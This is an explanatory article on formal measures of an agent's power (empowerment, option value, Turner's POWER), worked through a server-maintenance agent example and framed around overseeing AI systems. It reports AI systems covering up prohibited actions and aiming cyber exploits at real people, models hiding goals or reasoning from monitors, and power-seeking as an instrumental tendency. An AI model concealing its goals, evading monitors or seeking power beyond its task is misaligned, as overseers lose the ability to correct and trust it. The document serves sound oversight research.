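# Measuring an agent's power: empowerment, option value and attainable utility

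## Why measure an agent's power without knowing its goals

In research on artificial agents, an agent's power means how much of the future it could bring about if it tried. An agent can be anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a robot, a trading program, a bacterium or a person. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure this power, mostly without first asking what the agent wants, and their measures fall into three families. Empowerment, from information theory, measures how much an agent's actions can shape what happens next. Option value, from economics, is the value of being able to choose later, with more information, instead of committing now. Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a given goal. Researchers turn it into a measure of power by averaging it over many goals, which the agent need not have.

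A chess program's goal is written down by its programmers, so it would be odd to leave it out when measuring the program's power, but nobody writes down the goals of a large language model. Developers train the model on text and then on feedback, and whatever goals it ends up with are stored somewhere in its billions of numerical weights. An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for keeping the system in check, cannot simply look them up. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presents a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, and acknowledges that the outputs of its earlier tools were complex.

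We can also look for a model's goals in its written reasoning, but this may be getting less useful. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A system with bad goals would also have a reason to hide them. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts much of the case for AI catastrophe, but he accepts this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), writing that a system that wanted to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans".

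Watching behaviour for longer gives only limited assurance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper, reviews results showing that a finite set of observations cannot, in general, certify good behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs. It adds that narrow properties of restricted systems may still be checkable.

It is often easier to see what a system could do than what it wants. Someone set up its accounts, spending limit and network access, and most of these settings are recorded in a configuration file. The proposal is therefore to set goals aside and measure the agent's control over the future directly. If an agent can bring about only one outcome, its goals make no difference, and the more outcomes it can choose among, the more its unknown goals matter. Such a measure might also catch what ordinary tests miss. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025),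 in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, point out that a benchmark only checks tasks its designers thought of, so it can miss both an agent that pursues something else and improvements in ability that none of the tasks test.

One weakness of the proposal is that an agent's permissions can differ from what it can actually do. The agent may lack the skill to use an account it has, or be clever enough to find a security hole that nobody listed. The overseer then has to estimate what the agent can do partly from its past behaviour, so finite observation is still a limitation, though a milder one.

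The proposal's usefulness depends partly on whether anyone can compute these measures outside toy settings. The definitions cover everything the agent could do, which is manageable when the agent is a dot on a grid and its reach can be found by counting squares. A working server has far more possible configurations than anyone could list. Its state also appears as text, and the same state can be worded in many ways. Song and colleagues built an estimator for such text and checked it against exact values on a 5-by-5 grid and a four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle before applying it to web browsing.

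It is also unclear whether a rise in measured power means the agent has made a dangerous gain in access, resources or influence. The measure could rise because the agent learned many new ways to format a log file, or stay flat while the agent did something important.

### The vocabulary

Most of this literature models an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process. For example, the agent might be a program that controls the heater in a room. A state describes the environment at one moment, at a chosen level of detail, such as "17 degrees, heater off". An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as "switch the heater on". The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, such as "heat whenever the room is below 19 degrees".

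A reward function attaches a number to each state and so represents one possible goal, such as "one point for every hour between 20 and 22 degrees, otherwise nothing". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes the environment without a reward function, as states, actions and the transitions between them. This makes a goal-free measure possible, because one can then add any goal and ask how well the agent could achieve it. A goal used only for this kind of test is called an auxiliary goal.

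The optimal value of a state, for a given reward function, is the most reward that the agent could collect from there with the best possible policy. For the comfort goal, a cold room with a working heater has a higher optimal value than a cold room with a broken one. Later reward counts for less, and the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets by how much. At a rate of 0.9 a point two hours away is worth 0.81 of a point now; at 0.99 it is worth about 0.98. A rate near 1 therefore means a long view. (Economists use the same phrase the other way round, so that a high rate means impatience.)

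In information theory, entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If someone sets a lamp's switch at random, seeing the lamp gives one bit of information about the switch's position, or none if the wire is cut.

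Mutual information is symmetric, so a switch gives as much information about a lamp as the lamp gives about the switch. Mutual information alone therefore cannot show which one controls the other. Empowerment avoids this problem because its definition lets the agent choose its actions freely. It is the largest mutual information between those actions and the later state that any way of choosing the actions could produce.

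### Where the measures came from

Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies living things by building simulated ones, invented empowerment as something agents should seek. They were looking for a motive that could serve any organism in any body. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed that an organism with nothing more specific to do should keep its options open. Its companion paper by the same researchers, *Empowerment*, gives examples: sugar lets a bacterium survive longer and reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Good Othello players also prefer positions that leave them more moves. A later introduction to the field, also titled *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), uses the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with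 no bottle to open.

Economists had reached a related idea three decades earlier while studying irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should count the lost chance to reconsider against any irreversible step, such as building over wild land. In 1979 David Kreps published a theory of why people who do not yet know what they will want may prefer a larger menu of later choices.

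In AI safety, the same quantity became a concern. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued informally that agents with very different goals would all find resources and survival useful. From 2019, Turner and colleagues formalized this argument by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and proving that, in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

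### Power held, power sought, and power that endangers others

An agent's power is a fact about its situation, whether or not it uses that power. A caretaker with a master key has a good deal of power over a building even if she never opens a door. Klyubin and colleagues made this distinction from the start, defining empowerment by the change an agent could make in principle, which in general differs from the change it actually makes. An agent can therefore have high empowerment while doing nothing.

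Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking if it leads to states where the agent has more power than some other available action would have given it. The definition does not depend on the agent's motive. An agent that gains access to an administrator's account by accident while looking for a log file has taken a power-seeking action, but an agent that wants such an account and has no way to get one has not. Readers who take "power-seeking" to describe an agent's character will misread results that use the term this way.

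Thorstad's main complaint is that safety researchers slide from one of these claims to another. Bostrom wrote that certain things help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims by pointing out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also distinguishes a third claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and argues that the catastrophe argument needs it. These distinctions are sound, but the bank example offers limited reassurance because it applies only to agents with scruples, and an overseer cannot directly tell whether a trained system has them. Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real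 people and systems, or tried to cover up actions that their instructions prohibited. These cases fall far short of permanent disempowerment, but they are a reason not to assume that a system has scruples.

Whether power endangers others depends on what they lose. The controller of a hospital's backup generator has great influence over the patients, but it makes them safer. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that safety work needs both a way to recognise an AI that is amassing power and a way to track the power that humans keep, since people could lose control through many small transfers that each look harmless.

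A single measure of power does not work well for both an AI and the person it affects. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) illustrates this with an AI that can only give advice. If the person who takes the advice is resourceful, a symmetric measure may count that person's abilities as the AI's power. It may also fail to detect the harm in a message that has no immediate effect but closes off the person's later options. The paper therefore defines the AI's power and the person's loss of power separately. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) concentrates on the human side, with axioms for scoring one person's power across all the goals that person might hold.

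### A maintenance agent

Suppose a company has a software agent maintain one server. When the agent is switched off, it can bring about only one outcome. With a user account, it can put the server into any of 4 final configurations with a single command, and with an administrator account, any of 16.

The example is deliberately simple. Commands always work, so luck plays no part. Final configurations are permanent, so the agent makes only one choice. At first, there is no way to move from one account to the other.

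In the terms above, being off, being logged in as a user and being logged in as an administrator are three states, and each final configuration is another state, which the server never leaves. Each command is an action, and a policy is in effect a choice of command. A reward function assigns a number to every final configuration. An operator who cares about security would assign high numbers to configurations with up-to-date patches, while one who cares about speed might rank the same configurations differently.

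While the accounts are sealed off from each other, the agent can have more or less power but cannot seek more, because none of its commands leads to a stronger position. It can seek power once the user account contains a command that opens the administrator account. The counts 4 and 16 do not show whether the agent is a danger to other people. The administrator account threatens the operators if one of its 16 configurations deletes their logins, but not if all 16 are colour schemes for the login page.

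## Computing empowerment in a known environment

The maintenance agent can reach 4 final configurations from the user account and 16 from the administrator account. Counting outcomes like this works only if every command does what it should. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that also covers unreliable actions, so they borrowed the idea of capacity from communication theory. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information a sender can get through it with the best choice of signals. In their measure, the agent is the sender, its actions are the signals and its own sensors are the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which runs through the environment.

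For an agent in state s, the definition is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state of the agent's sensors after the last action. The distribution p(a) assigns a probability to every possible sequence a, and I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the sequence and the sensor state. The table p(s′ | a) describes the environment by listing the probability of each sensor state after each sequence when the agent starts from s. In a known environment, this table is already available, and it stays fixed while p(a) varies.

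Mutual information is also a difference between two entropies:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the agent's action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads the formula as a combination of variety and control. An agent that can only roll a die can produce six outcomes but cannot control which one occurs. Knowing that it rolled does not help us guess the number, so the two terms are equal and its empowerment is zero.

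The definition takes a maximum because it concerns what the agent could do. If it used the agent's usual behaviour instead, an agent that always did the same thing would score zero, however many accounts it held. The measurement must also exclude correlations between actions and outcomes that the actions don't cause. Suppose the maintenance agent restarts a service only at night, when traffic falls anyway. Its logs would show a strong correlation between restarts and low traffic, although the restarts have no effect on traffic. Salge and colleagues therefore require p(s′ | a) to describe what happens when someone sets the action from outside, so that a common cause such as the time of day cannot produce the correlation.

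### Reliable and unreliable actions

If every action has one certain result, the second entropy is zero. The first is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm, to base 2, of their number. Salge and colleagues give this proof, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) repeats it for the general case of a discrete, deterministic environment. For the maintenance agent:

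- switched off, it has one possible outcome and log2 1 = 0 bits;
- with the user account, it has 4 outcomes and log2 4 = 2 bits;
- with the administrator account, it has 16 outcomes and log2 16 = 4 bits.

Only distinct outcomes count, so a hundred extra commands that duplicate existing results would leave the administrator account at 4 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes. The bits from independent abilities add up, so an administrator of two separate servers has 8 bits, or 256 combinations of outcomes.

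If a two-way switch leaves the lamp in the wrong state 10% of the time, someone who sees the lamp can't be sure which position the agent chose. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a 90/10 gamble, −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the agent has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of empowerment. A 10% failure rate removes almost half the agent's control because a failure looks the same as a success with the switch in the opposite position. If a failure instead made the lamp flicker, whichever position the agent had chosen, only the failed attempts would be lost and the agent would have 0.9 bits. A switch that fails half the time gives 0 bits, but one that always fails gives a full bit, since the agent can choose the opposite position.

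### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The two positions of that switch are symmetric, so choosing each half the time is clearly best. Usually the best p(a) is not obvious, and researchers find it with an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. Suppose a service on the server is down and the agent can either wait, which always leaves it down, or restart it, which brings it up half the time.

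1. Start with equal probabilities for all the actions, here 0.5 each.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall. The service comes up with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and stays down with probability 0.75.
3. Score each action by how far its own outcomes differ from this overall mix. The score is the sum, over outcomes, of p(s′ | a) × log2 [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]. Waiting scores log2 (1/0.75) = 0.415. Restarting scores 0.5 × log2 (0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log2 (0.5/0.75) = 0.208.
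4. Average the scores, weighting each by its action's probability. The result, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information under the current p(a).
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 raised to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Restarting falls to 0.464 and waiting rises to 0.536. Go back to step 2.

| Round | Probability of restarting | Score of waiting | Score of restarting | Empowerment estimate (bits) |
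|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit the two scores are equal, and moving probability from one command to the other no longer helps. The true value lies between the current estimate and the highest score, so the gap between them limits how much the estimate can still rise. In their text games, Song and colleagues stop when a round changes the result by less than a millionth of a bit. Every action must start with a probability above zero, because the updates multiply probabilities and an action that starts at zero stays there.

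A simpler method is to skip the maximisation and assume the agent acts uniformly at random. Here that underestimates empowerment by only 0.011 bits, but the error can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. Under uniform random actions the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). Empowerment is 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, because the maximising rule chooses the odd action half the time and splits the other half among the 99.

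Dead ends make the gap between the random-action estimate and the maximum grow with the number of steps. Jung and colleagues also work through an environment with three states, one of which the agent can never leave. In one of the other states, the agent's two actions lead with certainty to different results. Over five steps the agent has 32 possible action sequences, and most of them end in the trap. Choosing actions uniformly at random then gives the equivalent of 1.14 distinct choices, while the maximum stays at 2. This matters to an overseer because the same problem arises with a maintenance agent that has 99 harmless commands and one command that wipes the disk. Random testing would rate that agent as nearly powerless.

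### What the agent can perceive

The original definition of empowerment counts only control that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to the organism.

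Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea on an endless grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells from any starting point, so its empowerment is log2 61 = 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box. A box that the agent cannot move gets in its way, and empowerment near the box drops slightly, to as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can both push and see the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions, because the same final cell counts once for each place the box might have ended up. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

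Defining S′ as the agent's own sensor readings suits a theory of how organisms evolve better than it suits oversight. By that measure, a maintenance agent that can delete backups but can't check whether they exist would have no empowerment over them. The mathematics doesn't require S′ to be the agent's own sensors, though. *The Geometry of Empowerment* uses the state of the environment instead, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) writes the choice into the formula as a matrix that picks out which parts of the state count. Whoever takes the measurement then has to make that choice. In the box example, the agent's abilities are the same whether or not it sees the box, yet near the box the results differ by almost two bits.

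### Looking further ahead

Suppose the user account gains a command that opens the administrator account, whose 16 configurations include the user's 4. In one step, the agent can reach 5 outcomes (the 4 configurations and being logged in as administrator), or 2.32 bits. In two steps, it can reach all 16 configurations, or 4 bits. The new command therefore adds only 0.32 bits to one-step empowerment, while two-step empowerment is the same for the user account as for the administrator account.

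A longer horizon takes more computation. With 16 commands and ten steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences. If the actions are reliable, one can count the states the sequences reach without listing them all, but with noise the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs a probability for each sequence. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences, so with 5 actions every extra step multiplies it by 25. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the algorithm also solves each state as a separate problem, whereas the standard method for computing optimal values reuses results from neighbouring states. Because exact calculation with noise soon becomes infeasible, Salge and colleagues describe an approximation that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and extends those from their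 end points.

Klyubin and colleagues also mapped empowerment in a 10-by-10 maze at several horizons. At one step, only the adjacent walls matter, and scores range from 1 to 2.32 bits. At five steps they range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable cells, and at ten steps the best cell reaches 85 of the 100. The high-scoring cells tend to have the shortest average distance to all other cells. This is surprising because average distance depends on the whole maze, while empowerment here is computed over at most ten steps. The pattern need not hold in other environments. A predator in the maze would change which cells are good to be in without changing any distances, and a pushable box has no effect on the score of an agent too far away to reach it within the horizon.

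Looking too far ahead is also a problem. Over 100 steps the agent can get from any cell in the maze to any other, so every cell scores log2 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one position to another. Very detailed sensors can also give every cell the same score. If the sensors record every action the agent has taken, every action sequence leads to a different sensor state, wherever the agent starts.

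Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid collects a passenger and drops them off. Central cells scored high and corners low, as expected. Scores also rose within two steps of the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, near the destination. The calculation includes no goal of delivering the passenger. These cells score higher because from them the agent can pick up or drop off the passenger within three steps, which it cannot do from elsewhere.

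### Plans fixed in advance and actions that respond

So far the agent has committed to its whole sequence of actions before starting. Suppose the maintenance agent has to log in before choosing between two configurations. At each login, the server randomly assigns one configuration to each of two commands and shows the assignment on the login screen. If the agent fixes its plan in advance, each command is equally likely to produce either configuration, so the agent has 0 bits of empowerment over the final configuration. If it reads the screen before choosing a command, it has 1 bit.

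*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid where it matters a great deal whether the agent can observe its position before each action. A safe corridor opens onto a square marked out like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right moves are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action drops the agent into a trap that it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that does not observe its position soon loses track of which colour it is on. Gregor and colleagues computed exact empowerment for fixed sequences of one to six actions. The square scored low, and lower still for longer sequences, so an agent that sought empowerment by this measure would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and their trained agent learned to do so.

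They replaced the sequence of actions with a choice among policies, each of which can react to events until it stops, and measured how much that choice tells about the final state. In noisy grids the gap was wide:

| Grid | Steps | States reached, fixed plans | States reached, responsive policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

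These figures are what trained agents achieved, which may fall short of the true maximum, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by training alone. Salge and colleagues had expected responsive actions to make little difference in most scenarios. That is true where actions are reliable, because an agent that can predict everything learns nothing by observing, but not in noisy environments over long horizons.

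Another approach keeps the individual actions and changes the measure. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Philippe Capdepuy with replacing mutual information with directed information, which adds up, over the steps, how much information the actions so far give about the newest state, given the states before it. The agent may choose each action in light of what has already happened. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion that computes the quantity one step at a time. Over T steps it is at most T × log2 of the number of actions, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it is never lower than the fixed-plan value. They apply it to the whole path rather than just the end point, so with reliable actions it equals log2 of the number of distinguishable paths. Two routes to the same configuration count as two outcomes, so results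 from this version are not comparable with counts of final states.

### Continuous states and actions

A motor can turn at any speed and a joint can stop at any angle, so there are no separate outcomes to count. In theory, empowerment can then be infinite, because an agent that could set and read an angle exactly could store any amount of information in its infinitely many digits. Noise keeps the value finite by blurring nearby outcomes together.

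Dividing the range into bins and counting those makes an agent near the edge of a bin appear to have more control than it does. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.0, every step still rounds to 1. At 1.5, it can step to 1.3, which rounds to 1, or to 1.7, which rounds to 2, so it appears to have more control although the line is the same at both positions.

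Jung and colleagues avoid bins by assuming Gaussian noise and running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on random samples of outcomes. Their results depend on how much noise they assume. With too little, every action counts as different and every state gets the top score, and with too much, the differences vanish. They set the level for each problem by trial and error, and say they know no better way.

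A faster method treats the environment as approximately linear. Shah and colleagues give the current version. They treat the actions as small nudges to what the system would do by itself, and keep only the part of the response that is proportional to the actions. They assume that the agent draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, and they add Gaussian noise to the sensors. They then find the action distribution that maximizes empowerment under a limit P on the average squared size of the actions. Without this limit, the agent could overcome any noise by acting with unlimited force.

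The linear approximation splits the agent's influence into separate directions, such as "changes the angle" and "changes the speed". Each direction has a gain g, which is the square of how far a unit action moves the outcome, divided by the variance of the noise. A direction that receives an amount P of the strength contributes ½ log2 (1 + gP) bits. The last step of the recipe, called water-filling, divides the strength among the directions. At first, all of it goes to the direction with the highest gain. Each additional unit adds fewer bits than the one before, and once it would add no more than it would in the second-best direction, the two share whatever is left. For example, with gains of 4 and 1, the second direction gets nothing until the first has received 0.75.

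The limit P, which reflects how strong the agent is assumed to be, can change which of two states scores higher. Suppose the agent has a single direction with a gain of 4 in one state, and two directions with a gain of 2 each in another. When P is 0.5, the first state scores 0.79 bits and the second 0.58. When P is 4, the first scores 2.04 and the second 2.32.

Salge and colleagues found such reversals in a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. Jung and colleagues had already shown that when the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, an agent that always picks the action leading to the highest three-step empowerment will swing it back and forth until it rises, then balance it upright. The pendulum moved almost as it did under a controller designed for that task. When Salge and colleagues raised P, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and in some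 of these runs the pendulum stayed there. A strong enough motor can move the pendulum directly from the bottom to any position.

The linear method also tends to smooth over sudden gains in ability, such as when a box comes within reach, which exact calculation on a grid detects clearly. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) offers an efficient algorithm for systems of this kind and relates empowerment to how sensitive the system is to small pushes. A maintenance agent that finds an administrator's password gains its new control all at once, so the discrete calculation is safer for such cases when there is enough compute to run it.

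## Computing option value and attainable utility in a known environment

Empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight. For the maintenance agent, a configuration that patches every security hole counts the same as one that only recolours the login page. Option value and attainable utility depend on how good the outcomes are. That depends on someone's goals, which the overseer doesn't know, so both measures average over many possible goals or circumstances.

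### What it is worth to decide later

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) study irreversible decisions. Suppose a planner can dam a valley. A dam built this year is worth 10, and one built next year is worth 9 because it loses a year of use. Leaving the valley wild is worth either 2 or 14, with equal probability, and the planner will learn which within the year.

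On average the wild valley is worth 8, so a planner who has to settle the matter today builds the dam and gets 10. A planner who waits keeps the valley wild if it turns out to be worth 14 and otherwise builds the dam for 9, which averages 11.5. In its simplest form, option value is the difference between these two results:

option value = E[max over choices of value] − max over choices of E[value]

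In the first term the planner chooses after learning, and in the second she chooses before. The option value here is 11.5 − 10 = 1.5. She only compares averages, so the result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. If the wild valley were worth either 2 or 8, she would build the dam whatever she learned, and the option value would be zero. It is also zero if she learns nothing. The chapter *Quasi-option value* in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis likewise states that waiting gains nothing unless further information can resolve the ignorance.

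Economists use "option value" for several quantities. Arrow and Fisher introduced the one now usually called quasi-option value, which is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting. A planner who waits but learns nothing ends up with the late dam, worth 9, so the quasi-option value is 11.5 − 9 = 2.5. Decision theorists call the 1.5 the value of information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two are distinct but one bounds the other. In this example they differ by 1, which is the value lost by waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates quasi-option value from the Dixit-Pindyck option value, which comes from work on when to postpone an investment. The maintenance agent loses nothing by waiting, so its value of information equals its quasi-option value, and the simple formula is enough.

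### Menus and unknown tastes

The planner was unsure about the valley, but people can also be unsure about what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who picks a menu now and one item from it later. Such a person may strictly prefer a canteen that serves both soup and salad to either of two canteens that serve only one of them. No fixed ranking of soup and salad can explain this, because a person who knows what she will want tomorrow judges a menu by its best item, and so finds the canteen with both only as good as the better of the other two.

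Kreps assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also needed a consistency condition: if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. He proved that anyone whose choices meet these conditions acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

V(M) = sum over possible tastes t of [the highest u(x, t) among the items x in M]

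where u(x, t) is how much she would like item x if she turned out to have taste t. Suppose she will want either soup or salad, with equal chances, and getting what she wants is worth 1. Each single-item canteen is then worth 0.5, and the canteen with both is worth 1.

This formula applies to agents if we replace the menu with the set of futures the agent can bring about from a state, and the tastes with goals. The value of the menu becomes the average, over goals, of how well the agent could do. This average measures the agent's flexibility even if the agent has one fixed goal, because the range of goals can represent the overseer's uncertainty instead of the agent's.

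Kreps's theorem doesn't determine how likely each taste is, because a taste that is half as likely but twice as strong leads to the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, recovered a unique set of possible tastes from a richer set of choices. An overseer has no such choices to study, so it has to pick the goals and their weights.

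An agent's choices also differ from a canteen visit in that each one leads to a new menu. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to such sequences of decisions. Its formulas define a menu's current value from the values of the menus that may follow. Researchers use the same kind of recursion to compute optimal values in Markov decision processes.

### From attainable utility to POWER

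The attainable utility of a state, for a given auxiliary goal, is the optimal value the agent could reach from that state. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a factory robot spills paint, which lowers attainable utility for the many goals that involve a clean floor but not for goals unrelated to the floor. Turner mainly used attainable utility to penalise agents for changing it.

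In a known environment, the calculation works backwards from the end. Suppose the maintenance agent is logged in as a user, and the auxiliary goal gives 0.3 points for each step spent logged in and 0.8 for each step in the best of the 4 configurations. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in that configuration forever is worth 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. The user account is then worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5. If the environment contains loops, there is no end to start from, so one guesses a value for every state and repeatedly replaces it with the state's own reward plus the discounted value of the best next state, until the values converge.

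Averaging these optimal values over many goals gives a first measure of power, but Turner and colleagues found two faults in it. It credits the agent with the reward for the state it is already in, over which it has no control. It also grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, because a long view adds up more and more steps. Their measure, POWER, corrects both. With g as the discount rate and V*(s) as the optimal value of state s for the reward function R, it is

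POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward, which in the example leaves 7.5 − 0.3 = 7.2. The remaining rewards start one step later, and their weights add up to g + g² + g³ + … = g/(1 − g), which is 9 when g is 0.9. Multiplying by (1 − g)/g divides by that total and gives 0.8, the reward per step in the best configuration. POWER is therefore on the scale of a single step's reward at any discount rate, and it converges to a finite value as g approaches 1.

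Subtracting the present reward can't change how states rank if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, because it takes the same average amount from each state. The subtraction matters when the goals favour some states over others. Without it, an agent in a state that most goals reward would look powerful just for being there.

Turner and colleagues work out POWER for three states, with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1:

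- If the agent can never leave the state, POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw.
- If it can stay or visit a neighbouring state from which it must come straight back, POWER is (2/3 + g/2)/(1 + g), or 0.59 at g = 0.9.
- If it can stay, or move to a neighbouring state and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

An agent that must return home immediately after each visit to a neighbouring state gets the higher of two randomly drawn rewards on every other step and its home state's reward on the steps between. As the discount rate approaches 0, only the next step matters, so the agent's POWER approaches 2/3, the same as if it could stay at the neighbour. As the discount rate approaches 1, its POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.58.

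POWER also has an upper bound, which is the highest reward in any state, averaged over goals. An agent reaches this bound if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there.

### POWER for the maintenance agent

Suppose the rewards for each configuration and for being switched off are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose freely among n outcomes gets the highest of n draws. On average, the draws divide the interval into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest is at n/(n + 1). An agent that had to commit before learning the goal would average 1/2 whichever configuration it chose, so the option value of choosing afterward is POWER minus 1/2.

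| Position | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 |
| User account | 4 | 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Administrator account | 16 | 4 | 16/17 = 0.94 | 0.44 |

Moving from user to administrator adds 2 bits of empowerment, as much as moving from off to user, but only 0.14 of POWER, because the best of four draws already averages 0.8 and no draw can exceed 1. Going from 16 outcomes to 1,000 would add less than 0.06. An alarm set for any rise of 0.1 would therefore go off when the agent became an administrator, but not for any further gain. For this distribution of goals, dividing POWER by 1 − POWER gives the number of outcomes, which makes large gains visible again.

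The timing of a rise in POWER can also mislead, because most of the rise may come before the agent acts. Suppose again that the user account gains a command that opens the administrator account. At a discount rate of 0.9, the new command raises the POWER of the user account from 0.80 to 0.91. Opening the administrator account then adds only 0.03, or 0.003 at a discount rate of 0.99. Opening it is still a power-seeking action, because every alternative leaves the agent in a permanent configuration with a POWER of 1/2. Turner and colleagues prove a related result, that if the agent can move between two states in either direction in one certain step, the POWER of those states differs by at most (1 − g) times the range of possible rewards.

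### How much depends on the choice of goals

POWER levels off in the table because rewards are drawn uniformly, so a typical goal gives several of the 16 configurations almost as much reward as the best one. If each goal instead gives a reward of 1 to one configuration and 0 to everything else, and all 16 goals are equally likely, POWER is 0 when the agent is off, 0.25 with the user account and 1 with the administrator account. Moving from the user account to the administrator account then adds 0.75 instead of 0.14, although the server has not changed.

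A different distribution can reverse the ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the terminal state, that state has the maximum POWER. In the maintenance example, a goal of being switched off gives the off state a POWER of 1 and both accounts 0. Suppose instead that the goal is to be off with probability q, and that otherwise the rewards are uniform draws as before. The off state then scores higher than the user account once q exceeds 23%, and higher than the administrator account once q exceeds 31%. Operators who worry about the agent might well give "switched off" that much weight.

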